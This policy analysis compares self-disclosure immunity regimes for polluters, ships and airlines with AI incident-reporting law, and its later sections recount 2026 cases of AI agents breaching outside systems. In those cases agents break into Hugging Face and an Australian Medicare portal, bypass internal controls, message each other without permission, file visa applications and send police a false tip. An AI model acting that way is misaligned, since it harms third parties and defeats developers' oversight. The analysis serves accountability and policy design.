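Part of this pattern arises because the policy excludes violations that cause serious harm. The ordinary cases also reflect where inspectors chose to look, rather than how common each kind of violation was. Even so, many illegal emissions are more serious than a missing form but don't cause serious harm, and companies disclosed few of them. Based on the percentages, companies disclosed about 290 violations other than reporting failures in six years, while ordinary enforcement found nearly 14,000.

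Missing paperwork can matter because firefighters, for example, need to know when a building contains acid. Soon after the GTE case, ten other telecommunications companies used the policy to reach agreements covering 1,300 violations at more than 400 sites. One company's disclosure may therefore prompt others to look for the same fault.

Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest that the structure of the discount may steer companies toward disclosing paperwork. A company that reports pays only the economic benefit, so reporting lowers its expected penalty when

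gravity part as a share of the full penalty > chance of escaping detection

GTE's economic benefit was only $52,264, while the gravity part that the agency waived was $2.38 million, or 98% of the total, so reporting made sense for GTE even if it saw only a 3% chance of getting caught. For a factory that saved $1 million by not replacing worn pollution equipment and faced a $1 million gravity penalty, reporting would lower the expected penalty only if the chance of detection were above 50%. The rule that stops companies from profiting from violations therefore makes disclosure least attractive for the violations that save them the most money.

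This explanation is plausible but untested. Pfaff and Sanchirico had figures for the economic benefit in only eight of the disclosed cases, including GTE's, and in six of those it was about 2% of the penalty or less. Reporting failures may also be cheaper to find in an audit than illegal emissions. Lawsuits could matter too, because admitting to an illegal discharge gives private plaintiffs a better case than admitting to a late form. Some companies may have disclosed minor violations to distract the agency from major ones.

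### Inspections and disclosure

In *Turning Themselves In*, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied which facilities used the policy. Facilities were more likely to disclose if the agency had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them, or had singled them out for closer scrutiny in one of its initiatives. Larger facilities were also more likely to disclose. These results fit the earlier comparison of costs, in which immunity changes a company's decision only if the company sees a substantial risk of discovery.

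The agency has used this effect deliberately. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007) reports that the agency wrote to small steel mills, inviting them to disclose violations before it and the states began inspecting such mills more often.

*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased use of the policy. It compared all 551 companies that disclosed a violation between October 1998 and September 2000 with 551 randomly chosen companies that had violated the law in the same period and been caught. Companies are often caught through inspections, so the comparison group may have been inspected unusually often, which would hide the effect of inspections on disclosure. However, Stretesky and Gabriel (2005), as summarized by Toffel and Short, also used companies that regulators had caught as their comparison group, yet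 found more disclosure of air pollution violations in heavily inspected industries and regions. On balance, the evidence suggests that inspections encourage disclosure, though not every study found this.

Short and Toffel also compared two protections that usually come together. By 2001, about half the US states had their own laws or policies for companies that audit themselves. Some granted "audit privilege", which keeps audit documents out of court and so combines confidentiality with use protection. Others granted immunity from penalties for violations that a company found in an audit and disclosed. Short and Toffel found some evidence that state immunity increased disclosure to the EPA, but no evidence that audit privilege did.

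This is one of the few results that separate the effect of immunity from that of confidentiality for companies rather than workers. It makes sense, because privilege protects a company that looks for problems whether or not it reports them to the regulator. But only Rhode Island had immunity without privilege, so the comparison mainly shows what immunity adds when privilege already exists.

### What disclosing companies did next

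A company could disclose a violation, receive immunity and then carry on as before. To test whether this happens, Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, followed 688 facilities that had disclosed violations and about 19,300 that hadn't, all subject to the Clean Air Act. They matched each discloser with facilities in the same industry that had the same numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the previous two years.

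The researchers measured accidental releases of toxic chemicals, for example from a ruptured tank, at the facilities that had to report such releases. After disclosing, facilities had 20% fewer releases than expected based on the matched facilities, or about 0.35 fewer a year, compared with an average of 1.7 beforehand.

The improvement came mainly from facilities that already had clean records, where releases fell by 23%. At facilities with a recent violation or enforcement action, they fell by only 7%, which could easily be due to chance. Regulators seemed to recognize the difference. They inspected disclosers with clean records 23% less often than similar facilities that hadn't disclosed, but there was no sign that they inspected the other disclosers less.

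Toffel and Short (2011) reached a more favorable conclusion in the journal version. They found that disclosers improved both their environmental performance and their compliance with the rules, and judged that the lighter inspections were warranted.

However, the facilities reported their own releases, so some of the improvement could be due to under-reporting. The managers who disclosed may also have already decided to run cleaner plants, and matching on past inspections and violations can't rule this out. The studies are therefore better evidence that disclosure is a sign of a careful company than that it causes companies to take more care. They also didn't measure whether facilities had corrected the violations they disclosed.

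### Effects on violations

Stafford (2005), in *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*, looked for changes among all the companies that could use the policy, including those that never did. The study followed, from 1992 to 2001, about 9,500 facilities that produced or managed large amounts of hazardous waste. Stafford counted the violations that inspectors found, excluded disclosed ones, and adjusted for the fact that inspectors find violations only at facilities they visit.

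| Policies in force | Chance that a typical facility commits a violation in a year | Chance of an inspection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 30% |
| Federal Audit Policy | 18% | 31% |
| Federal policy and state privilege | 15% | 28% |
| Federal policy, state privilege and state immunity | 16% | 32% |
| All of these and a state self-disclosure policy | 12% | 22% |

The fall from 21% to 18% is weak evidence for the federal policy. Most of the estimates behind it weren't statistically significant, and violations fell in one of the agency's regions but rose in another. The policy also started everywhere at once, so other changes in the mid-1990s could explain the difference. But Stafford found little reason to think that the federal or state policies had made companies less compliant, which somewhat eases the worry that immunity makes them careless.

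The state results are more informative because states adopted their policies at different times. Privilege was associated with fewer violations, even though Short and Toffel found no evidence that it increased disclosure. Both results could hold if privilege led companies to audit themselves and fix what they found without telling anyone. Pfaff and Sanchirico point out that a quiet repair might well be a success for the regulator, although the Audit Policy gives no credit for it.

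Adding immunity to privilege was associated with slightly more violations, but the difference of one percentage point is too small to mean much. States with both protections also inspected more. Stafford suggests they needed to, because lower penalties weaken the incentive to comply unless inspections become more likely.

### The Coast Guard's version for ships

The US Coast Guard adopted a similar policy for environmental crimes in November 2007. The insurer Steamship Mutual, in *USCG* (2007), says the Coast Guard modeled the policy on those of the EPA and the Justice Department. A shipping company must first set up a compliance management system that encourages its staff to prevent, detect and correct violations. If the company also meets the conditions for disclosure, the Coast Guard can choose not to refer the violation to the Justice Department for prosecution.

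This is a weaker promise than the EPA's waiver, because the Coast Guard doesn't control the punishment. The UK P&I Club's *Environmental Crimes Voluntary Disclosure Policy* (2007) warned shipowners that the Justice Department can prosecute without a referral, and that the Coast Guard may still recommend prosecuting individual managers or employees. A manager who ordered the crew to dump oily waste therefore has a personal reason to oppose disclosure, even if it would save the company a fine.

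The awards for informers should make the policy more attractive to companies, but there is no known count of how many have used it. *Crisis Averted* (2021), by the law firm K&L Gates, calls the policy a valuable way to avoid prosecution, but the firm advises shipowners and so isn't independent. The convictions for false oil record books also don't show how many companies disclosed their discharges instead.

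Shipowners also have to keep up with changes at the Justice Department, which in March 2026 introduced a single disclosure policy for all corporate crimes except antitrust offences. National Law Review's *Navigating DOJ's New Corporate Enforcement Landscape* (2026) says the policy differs notably from the department's earlier one on environmental crimes.

### Southwest Airlines and the uninspected aircraft

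The FAA has a separate program for airlines, the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program. An airline that discloses its own violation can also avoid a penalty if it stops the violation and fixes the cause.

According to the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, Southwest Airlines discovered on March 14, 2007, that it had missed mandatory inspections for cracks in the bodies of some of its Boeing 737s, and it told the FAA's principal maintenance inspector the next day. The rule required an inspection every 4,500 flights once an aircraft had made 35,000.

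The inspector encouraged Southwest to make a formal disclosure, which would let it avoid any penalty, and didn't order it to ground the aircraft. In the disclosure, Southwest said it had dealt with the problem, but it kept flying the aircraft for nine more days, on 1,451 flights with an estimated 145,000 passengers. The FAA accepted the disclosure, even though it had accepted multiple earlier ones.

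Southwest eventually found that 46 aircraft had needed the inspection, and about half a dozen of them had cracks. In March 2008, the FAA proposed a $10.2 million penalty. AIN (2008), an aviation news outlet, reported that it would be the largest ever if the airline paid it in full.

The disclosure was prompt and accurate about the missed inspections, but it failed on the correction, which was the part that mattered to passengers. An inspector could easily have checked the correction by asking for a list of the aircraft and looking up whether they were still flying.

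But the FAA's inspector already knew the aircraft were flying. According to later testimony from the DOT Office of Inspector General, the agency's internal reviews had found by April 2007 that the inspector was complicit, yet the agency didn't propose a penalty until March 2008. Requiring the inspector to confirm the repair wouldn't have helped if the same inspector could confirm it falsely. Somebody who had no part in accepting the disclosure needed to check it.

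The case shows that immunity can make a failure more dangerous if the regulator treats a report as proof of a repair. Without the disclosure program, the inspector would have found it harder to present a continuing violation as resolved. The case doesn't show that disclosure programs usually fail this way, because it became famous for being unusual and there is no comparable record of disclosures that airlines corrected properly.

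### How much checking is enough

A company has a reason to claim a repair it hasn't made if the repair costs money and nobody checks. The developer in the earlier example faced a sanction of 10 and a correction cost of 5. With regulatory immunity, it can save 5 by falsely reporting that it has fixed the fault. If a check exposes the lie, the developer loses its immunity and has to pay for both the sanction and the repair, a total of 15. The regulator would then have to check at least a third of repairs to make lying unprofitable, since a third of 15 is the 5 that the developer saves by lying.

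An additional penalty of 35 for a false statement would raise the total loss from being caught to 50, so checking one repair in ten would be enough. This assumes that checks always expose false claims. If inspectors miss or excuse half of them, the regulator has to check twice as many repairs.

The EPA relies on this kind of sampling for its simplest cases. When a company discloses certain reporting violations through the agency's website and certifies that it meets all nine conditions, it automatically receives a notice that it will not be penalized. The notice is valid only if the disclosure is accurate and complete, and the agency has said it will spot-check disclosures, according to National Law Review. This is reasonable for a late form, because the agency can see whether the form has arrived, but it would be a poor way to confirm that a company had repaired a leaking tank.

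Later work by Short and Toffel suggests that checks matter more than threats in getting companies to keep their promises to police themselves. Companies followed through mainly when regulators were watching them, according to the account of their findings in the Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else*. Heavier penalties for false claims may therefore not fully replace inspections, even though either can produce the same expected penalty.

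A regulator also has to decide what counts as a correction. Southwest could have removed the immediate danger within hours by grounding the aircraft. Inspecting them and repairing the cracks would have taken longer, and the airline would still have needed to find out why its maintenance system had missed the inspections. An inspector can confirm on the first day that the aircraft are grounded, but may need months to learn whether the maintenance system now works. The pilot railroads had trouble with this last step too, even with review teams dedicated to it.

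Regulators could deal with this by making immunity provisional. A company would receive it on reporting a failure, keep it by stopping the danger at once, and secure it permanently only after an independent inspector had confirmed the repair. The uncertainty before that confirmation might discourage a few disclosures. The regulator could limit this effect by stating in advance exactly what the inspector will test and by when.

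## What AI developers must report and what protection they have

The main reporting laws for AI developers, in California and the European Union, require them to report certain serious incidents. Unlike the EPA's policy for polluters, neither law waives a penalty in return. In December 2026, the White House told federal agencies to look for ways to ease liability for companies that voluntarily report cyber incidents, and gave the agencies a year to do it.

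### California's narrow duty

SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, took effect in January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", meaning companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the text on CounselStack, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

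The law recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such deception.

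A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

Most of the failures that developers disclosed in 2026 arguably fall outside this list. Agents entered other companies' servers and filed visa applications, but nobody is known to have died or been hurt. That leaves the fourth kind, which requires deceiving the developer, and an agent that gets out through a gap in network security hasn't necessarily done that. The strongest candidate is OpenAI's breakout in July, when agents bypassed the company's internal controls, as Merken and Scarcella reported. Whether OpenAI had to report it under SB 53 depends on how the agents bypassed those controls and on how much evidence of catastrophic risk the episode provides, and lawyers could dispute both.

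An unexpected evaluation result counts as a critical safety incident only if the model deceives its developer. Some test results may still reach the state, because the largest developers must send it summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

Even a developer that has to report an incident can comply without being very candid. The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and it must say whether the incident involved internal use of the model. It doesn't have to cover the cause, earlier warnings or the repair. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but isn't obliged to.

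SB 53 exempts the reports from the state's open-records law and requires the Office of Emergency Services to anonymize the annual summary it sends to the legislature and governor. There are so few frontier developers that anonymizing the summary may not hide much. The first summary is due on January 1, 2027, according to State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The office and the state attorney general can also share the reports with other state agencies and the federal government, after considering trade secrets and security. The reporting provisions contain no use protection or immunity.

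Members of the public can report incidents too. If an AI agent enters a company's server, that company could tell the state before the developer does, which makes it a little riskier for the developer not to report.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will give large developers 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that it has occurred. A slow internal investigation could therefore delay the deadline. Under the EPA's policy, by contrast, the reporting period starts when any employee has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. New York can fine developers for failing to report and for making false statements, and penalties for false statements have the best evidence behind them.

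Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The European Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. A voluntary Code of Practice, which many of the large developers have signed, sets reporting deadlines that depend on the harm.

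| Law | Deadline | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The fines differ enough to change a developer's decision. Suppose that reporting a breakout would cost a developer a hypothetical $20 million in lawsuits, lost reputation and repairs. If discovery of a hidden breakout would add only California's $1 million fine to that cost, reporting is cheaper on average once the chance of discovery reaches 95%. New York's $3 million fine lowers that threshold to 87%. For a developer with a turnover of $10 billion, the EU's maximum fine is $300 million, which lowers it to about 6%.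 Regulators seldom impose the maximum, so the real gap is probably smaller. The comparison also matters only for incidents that the law clearly covers.

In the EU, it isn't always easy to tell whether a provider must report an AI safety failure. The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system's malfunction directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An agent that breaks into a server and copies nothing may have caused none of these. If it reads customers' personal data, the provider might have to report the incident, because EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right.

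The Code makes the boundary less clear because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, a category that isn't in the Act's definition. A provider that has signed the Code would be wise to report such a breach within five days, but one that hasn't could argue that it had no duty to report it. The definition also refers to AI systems that malfunction, while the duty falls on providers of models, so it is debatable how far the duty applies to a model still in testing.

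The Code states that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing. This is weaker than use protection because a regulator, though it can't treat the report as a confession, can still investigate the facts in it and rely on them. The Code also isn't legislation, so a victim's lawyer could submit the same report to a national court. The provision probably helps developers by making an early report easier to approve, before the company knows who was at fault.

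### Other duties that can apply to an AI failure

An AI failure can also trigger ordinary American disclosure rules. Merken and Scarcella list the main ones. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people whose personal information a breach has exposed, and federal laws add duties in industries such as health care and finance. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misleads customers about the safety of its products, for example by concealing a known weakness.

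These rules address harm to investors or consumers, so they may not cover alarming behavior in a test. In some cases the duty to report may fall on the victim instead of the developer, because the victim's data leaked.

Federal law sets a broader reporting duty for critical infrastructure, but it is not yet in effect. The rule to implement it missed its October 2025 deadline, and the White House has been reviewing it since October 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

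One bill in Congress would require AI developers to report dangerous AI behavior, such as attempts to evade human oversight, even if no one was hurt. It would cover many of the control failures that SB 53 leaves out, but it relies on a legal duty to report rather than on legal protection for developers that do. Another congressional proposal would let the commerce secretary ask companies for evidence that they are taking reasonable precautions.

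### From a demand in October to an offer in December

The federal government first acted in October 2026, when the White House's new Super Intelligence Task Force told AI companies to report rogue behavior by their products and fix it immediately (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). (The administration calls AI "super intelligence.") A State Department spokesman said that Anthropic's visa applications had prompted the demand.

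The demand combines a report with a fix, as a corrected disclosure does. But the task force is advisory and can't fine a company that ignores it. Its leverage depends on what other agencies and federal customers might do. The joint guide by NIST, NSA and CISA defines control failures and near misses, which could help developers decide what to report, but it is also voluntary.

The task force discussed reporting again on November 12. According to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026), its vice chair, Emil Michael, described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. The group also discussed letting critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy firms, report vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences. This legal relief was for companies that AI agents might attack, rather than for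 the agents' developers.

SB 53 allows California to accept compliance with the national standards in place of its own if they turn out to be at least as strict. A developer could then make one report rather than two, but failing to meet the federal standard would also violate California law. A purely voluntary federal scheme would be hard to treat as equivalent to a legal duty.

### What the memo of December 7 offers

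The White House issued its safe harbor memo on December 7. In the central passage, which Geller quotes, it instructed agencies to "immediately review their existing policies and authorities" on cyber vulnerabilities, incidents and reporting, and to take whatever lawful steps are needed to encourage voluntary sharing with the government and within industry.

The memo covers individuals and companies that report voluntarily to repair or prevent damage, according to *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진* (정, 2026), a Korean news report based on Bloomberg's account. Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, addressed the memo to the owners of critical infrastructure "and other sectors" in a statement carried by The News International's *White House sends urgent message to private sector over cyber threat information* (2026). AI developers can therefore plausibly use it, but the White House didn't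 write it specifically for them.

The memo doesn't appear to waive anything yet. Agencies have 12 months to examine their rules and propose ways to ease liability, and Stan writes only that a company that comes forward "could" be shielded. A developer that reports a break-in in January 2027 won't know which penalties, if any, the agencies will later waive. Cautious lawyers might advise it to wait for the rules, so the memo could delay some reports before it encourages others.

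Also, agencies can waive only their own penalties. The company whose server an AI agent entered could still sue unless legislation prevented it, and the memo doesn't bind California, New York or the European Commission.

The memo applies to incidents that companies have no legal duty to disclose, so it will cover fewer if Congress or the states require more reports. The EPA's immunity likewise covers less when the law requires more monitoring. The memo is also about cybersecurity. A hacker's misuse of a model fits that subject easily, as does an agent that breaks into a server. Twenty visa applications on a government website fit less well, and a test showing that a model could plan an attack may be neither an incident nor a vulnerability in the usual sense.

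Stan writes that, under the guidance, companies remain responsible for repairing the vulnerabilities they report and strengthening their defenses. 정 adds that they are also responsible for preventing a recurrence. Neither account describes a deadline, an inspection or a loss of protection for a company that doesn't do the work. Agencies could add those conditions when they write their rules. If they don't, companies will be expected to make repairs but their protection won't depend on it, which leaves room for another case like Southwest's.

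### The Justice Department's guidance

Four days earlier, the Justice Department had published nine pages of guidance on how prosecutors will judge companies' use of AI. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, reports that the guidance creates no new legal obligations and that the department doesn't want to be a "general regulator" of AI. Unplanned behavior by an AI system doesn't by itself make a company criminally liable. Prosecutors will look for willful participation or willful blindness.

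The guidance gives companies some credit for reporting themselves but promises them nothing. Detecting a problem early enough to repair and report it can "strongly support a finding" that a company's compliance program was working. Prosecutors weigh the quality of that program when they decide whether to bring charges. Telling an AI system to follow the law isn't enough, and companies should also be ready to explain which tools they use to track risks, what their AI is authorized to do and how managers learn of incidents.

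Only the department's general policy on corporate crime, introduced in March, offers firmer terms. Under that policy, a company that discloses a crime, cooperates and repairs the damage can generally expect to avoid prosecution. This helps only if the company has committed a crime, and the December guidance suggests that most control failures won't be crimes.

The reference to willful blindness may matter more. The developer in the earlier example was better off not reading its logs, but that becomes riskier if prosecutors treat a deliberate decision not to read them as willful blindness. This is a crude version of Pfaff and Sanchirico's proposal to fine firms more when they haven't investigated. It covers only extreme cases, because prosecutors would have to prove that the developer suspected a problem and chose not to find out.

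### Immunity for reports and immunity for documents

GovAI has proposed a trial of safe harbors, with separate follow-up on repairs. This is closer to immunity for corrected disclosures than anything now in force. Starting with a trial makes sense because little is known about how immunity affects companies, and a trial is easier to end than a statute.

Two other proposals would give developers much more protection in return for publishing documents. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in Congress in 2025, would protect developers from lawsuits over errors by AI tools that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use. The developer would have to publish documents describing what the model can do, how it performs and how the developer has instructed it to behave. Illinois's SB 3444 would give developers immunity from lawsuits if they publish safety documents.

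These bills grant immunity based on what a company writes before a failure. A developer could publish an accurate description of its model, suffer a breakout, tell nobody and still have immunity if sued. The RISE Act comes closest to requiring a corrected disclosure, because developers must update their documents within 30 days of discovering a significant new way the model fails. But updating a description of the model isn't the same as reporting the event, and it doesn't repair anything.

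Supporters of this approach can argue that documents help everyone who uses a model, while an incident report usually helps only after something has gone wrong. A doctor who knows a tool's error rate can check its answers. Developers would also know their legal position in advance, instead of depending on a regulator to accept their account of an incident.

The main objection, which Arlen and Kraakman raise against full immunity, is that a company must keep some liability to have a reason to prevent harm. Injured people would also lose their claims and get only a published document in exchange.

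Some evidence supports the view that fear of liability keeps companies quiet about AI. In a November 2026 report, described by Bureaucracy Times, GAO relayed experts' concern that uncertainty over liability is a key reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools voluntarily. One of its 16 policy options was long-term liability protection for sharing. GAO didn't count any reports, and these are experts' opinions, much like those of the hospital executives who predicted that publicity would discourage reporting.

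The White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, as Stanciuc reported, but in its memo it asks agencies to reduce the legal risk of admitting an incident. These aims are compatible only if the protection covers fines and leaves victims free to sue. Developers would then still face lawsuits, which are the larger part of their reason to stay silent.

### The 2015 Act is still in force

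Congress has twice let the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lapse, which is the nearest thing to a natural experiment in removing legal protection from companies. Besides the confidentiality and use protection described earlier, the Act limits companies' liability for sharing threat information and preserves their legal privilege, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*. People call both the Act and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA.

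The Act first expired on September 30, 2025. According to Bureaucracy Times, which cites the agency's guidance, its protections were not in effect from October 1 to November 12, 2025, or from January 31 to February 3, 2026. Some coverage of the December memo, including Stan's, described the Act as having lapsed in January but didn't mention that Congress then restored it. After another extension in September, the Act runs until December 11, 2026. Matishak (2026), in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, reported on December 8 that a House spending bill would extend it again.

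A long-term renewal has support in both parties. The obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, as Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains. The dispute is over his demand that the renewal stop officials from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech, not over whether companies deserve the protection. The News International describes the December memo as a temporary fix in case Congress fails to renew the Act, but the memo would be a poor substitute because an agency can't replace a statutory limit on lawsuits.

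### Did the lapse reduce sharing?

About a month into the first lapse, Nick Andersen, a senior official at the cybersecurity agency, said that sharing was "holding steady", according to The Record's *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says*. The statement is more credible because Andersen wanted Congress to renew the Act for ten years, and evidence of a collapse would have helped that case. But Andersen credited the agency's reputation for the result, so the agency also had something to gain from the statement.

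An opinion article published during the same lapse gives a very different account. In CyberScoop's *CISA’s expiration leaves a dangerous void in US cyber collaboration*, Michael Centrella of the security company SecurityScorecard wrote that the volume of threat indicators (technical clues such as malicious internet addresses) shared through formal channels had fallen by more than 70%. Centrella, who was arguing for renewal, attributed the figure to preliminary data from industry groups and federal partners but named no dataset.

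Both could be right if companies switched off automated feeds, which carry huge numbers of indicators, but kept phoning the same officials about serious attacks. Volume would then fall much further than useful sharing. Even if the 70% figure is accurate, the lapse may not have caused the whole drop, because the federal government was shut down for the same six weeks. A shutdown sends staff home and slows the handling of companies' submissions. The article's other figure, a 12% rise in detected ransomware activity at healthcare networks, has the same problem, and ransomware can rise for many reasons unrelated to American law.

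Michael Daniel, who leads an association through which security companies share threat data, told Roll Call in October 2026 that there hadn't been "too much change" without a long-term extension of the Act. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting to share. Congress had restored the Act by then, so his account is mainly evidence about the effects of unreliable protection rather than no protection. Thirty-five industry groups were more worried and wrote to Congress in November that the speed of sharing depends on the Act's legal certainty, but this is a prediction from groups that want the protection.

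No reliable count shows whether the lapse reduced sharing. The second lapse was too short to measure any effect, as it lasted about three days, two of them a weekend. The first was also a poor test because senators had already proposed restoring the protection retroactively, so a company could keep sharing and expect Congress to cover it later. The renewal of February 2026 did reach back to the original expiry date, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. Companies also had habits and contacts, built over ten years, that kept information moving.

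The Act would be an imperfect guide to AI failures even with a perfect count. A bank that shares a malicious internet address describes what an attacker did, which rarely embarrasses the bank. An AI developer reporting a breakout has to describe its own mistake. The Act doesn't specifically address AI, although Daniel argues that its definitions already cover much of what companies would need to share. Daniel would add newer threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model by training another one on its answers. Outsiders carry out these attacks too, and companies may go on sharing information about them with little protection while still keeping quiet about their own failures.

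## How AI developers disclosed failures in 2026

No law gave AI developers immunity for corrected disclosures in 2026, but they still disclosed some failures. Those disclosures are a baseline for judging what such immunity could add. The best-documented cases are control failures in which an AI agent working on a test or training task acted on a real system outside the company.

| Incident | When it happened | Who found it | When the developer told the victim | When the public learned |
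|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | July 11 to 13 | Hugging Face; OpenAI recognized its own role on July 20 | July 20 | July 16 from Hugging Face, July 21 from OpenAI |
| Agents uploaded malicious packages to RubyGems | May 11 | RubyGems; outside researchers later named OpenAI | Not before September 11, according to the researchers | May 12 from RubyGems, September 11 from the researchers |
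| An OpenAI agent entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June 18 | OpenAI, by August 12 | September 10 | September 23, from the prime minister |
| An Anthropic model filed 20 US visa applications | May and August | Anthropic | By October | October, from Anthropic |
| An Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip | July | Anthropic, in late September | Early October | October |

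(Hugging Face is a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, RubyGems distributes software for the Ruby programming language, and Medicare is Australia's public health insurance.)

In the three cases with a known detection date, the developer took longer to notice the failure than to tell the victim. Immunity directly affects only the delay in disclosure. OpenAI took up to 55 days to notice the Medicare breach and at least 29 more to report it. It notified Hugging Face on the day it recognized its own role in the break-in, which had begun nine days earlier.

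### What OpenAI said about Hugging Face

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an AI agent had attacked it, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer. On July 19, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to suspicious activity in their own network. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, staff then found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two because of the break-in, and both companies realized they might be investigating the same incident.

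By the time of OpenAI's disclosure, Hugging Face had contained the attack and somebody had alerted the FBI, according to the unnamed sources in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. Hugging Face had also seen the name of one of OpenAI's servers during its investigation, so it might soon have identified OpenAI itself. Staying silent would have been risky for OpenAI, so this disclosure is little evidence of how the company treats failures it could hide.

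The Record reported that OpenAI's first public statement, on July 21, didn't disclose what data the agents had accessed or how long they had been inside. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) listed other questions that the public couldn't yet answer: how OpenAI had detected the breach, whether there was a significant delay, whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents before, and how secure the test environment was.

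OpenAI answered many of these questions over the next five weeks. It gave a last-minute talk at the Black Hat security conference on August 5. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the events since May from that talk. The full technical report followed on August 26.

The most embarrassing question was whether there had been earlier warnings, and there had been several:

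- In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and using the internet without permission.
- On June 27, a security tool raised an alert about a test. The staff on call investigated and advised that the test didn't need to stop.
- On July 4, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7, four days before the break-in at Hugging Face.

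According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how significant the agents' messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with these missed warnings, so OpenAI's candor brought it bad headlines. The company may not have known all of this in July, since its investigators had to reconstruct months of activity.

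The August report still leaves gaps. It calls one affected company "Organization 1", which protects that company more than it protects OpenAI, and it doesn't fully explain why the warning in May never reached the people who needed it. OpenAI said it was still reviewing how its staff had responded.

OpenAI also revised its public description of the incident over time. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that the company added that four accounts on outside services had been used and said that Astra, its next model, wasn't involved. The technical report later disclosed that a different model from the same family as Astra had broken into OpenAI's own systems on July 19. The two statements don't conflict, but a customer waiting for Astra would probably have wanted both. The article argues that corrections like these aren't a failure of reporting as long as the company dates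 them and doesn't change its claims silently. A safe harbor should probably protect such corrections, or companies will wait until they are sure of everything before disclosing anything.

### The email to Australia

The Medicare breach is a better test of voluntary disclosure because the Australian government hadn't noticed it. OpenAI's security team found it while reviewing billions of past agent runs after the Hugging Face breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages released to parliament, reports that the team had documented the incident by August 12.

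On September 10, OpenAI emailed its report to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff opened the email about a day and a half later and confirmed the weakness on September 15. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then revealed the breach at the United Nations in New York, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). About two weeks of the delay in informing the public therefore came after OpenAI's report. A designated government contact for AI incidents might have saved much of that time.

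The email was fairly specific about what the model had done, and it offered a briefing and supporting evidence. But it said OpenAI had found no evidence of access to credentials, such as passwords and keys. OpenAI later said publicly that the model had retrieved some, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Investigators may have discovered this after the email was sent.

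OpenAI's agents had also visited three other Australian agencies. OpenAI told Victoria's health department on September 10, the crime statistics bureau in New South Wales on September 18, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on September 24. OpenAI said the last incident fell below its "disclosure thresholds" because the statistics the agents retrieved appeared to be public, but it hasn't explained what those thresholds are. It also said its agents had tried and failed to get around the institute's access controls, which sounds like a near miss. If so, the thresholds leave out the kind of event that GovAI wants developers to report.

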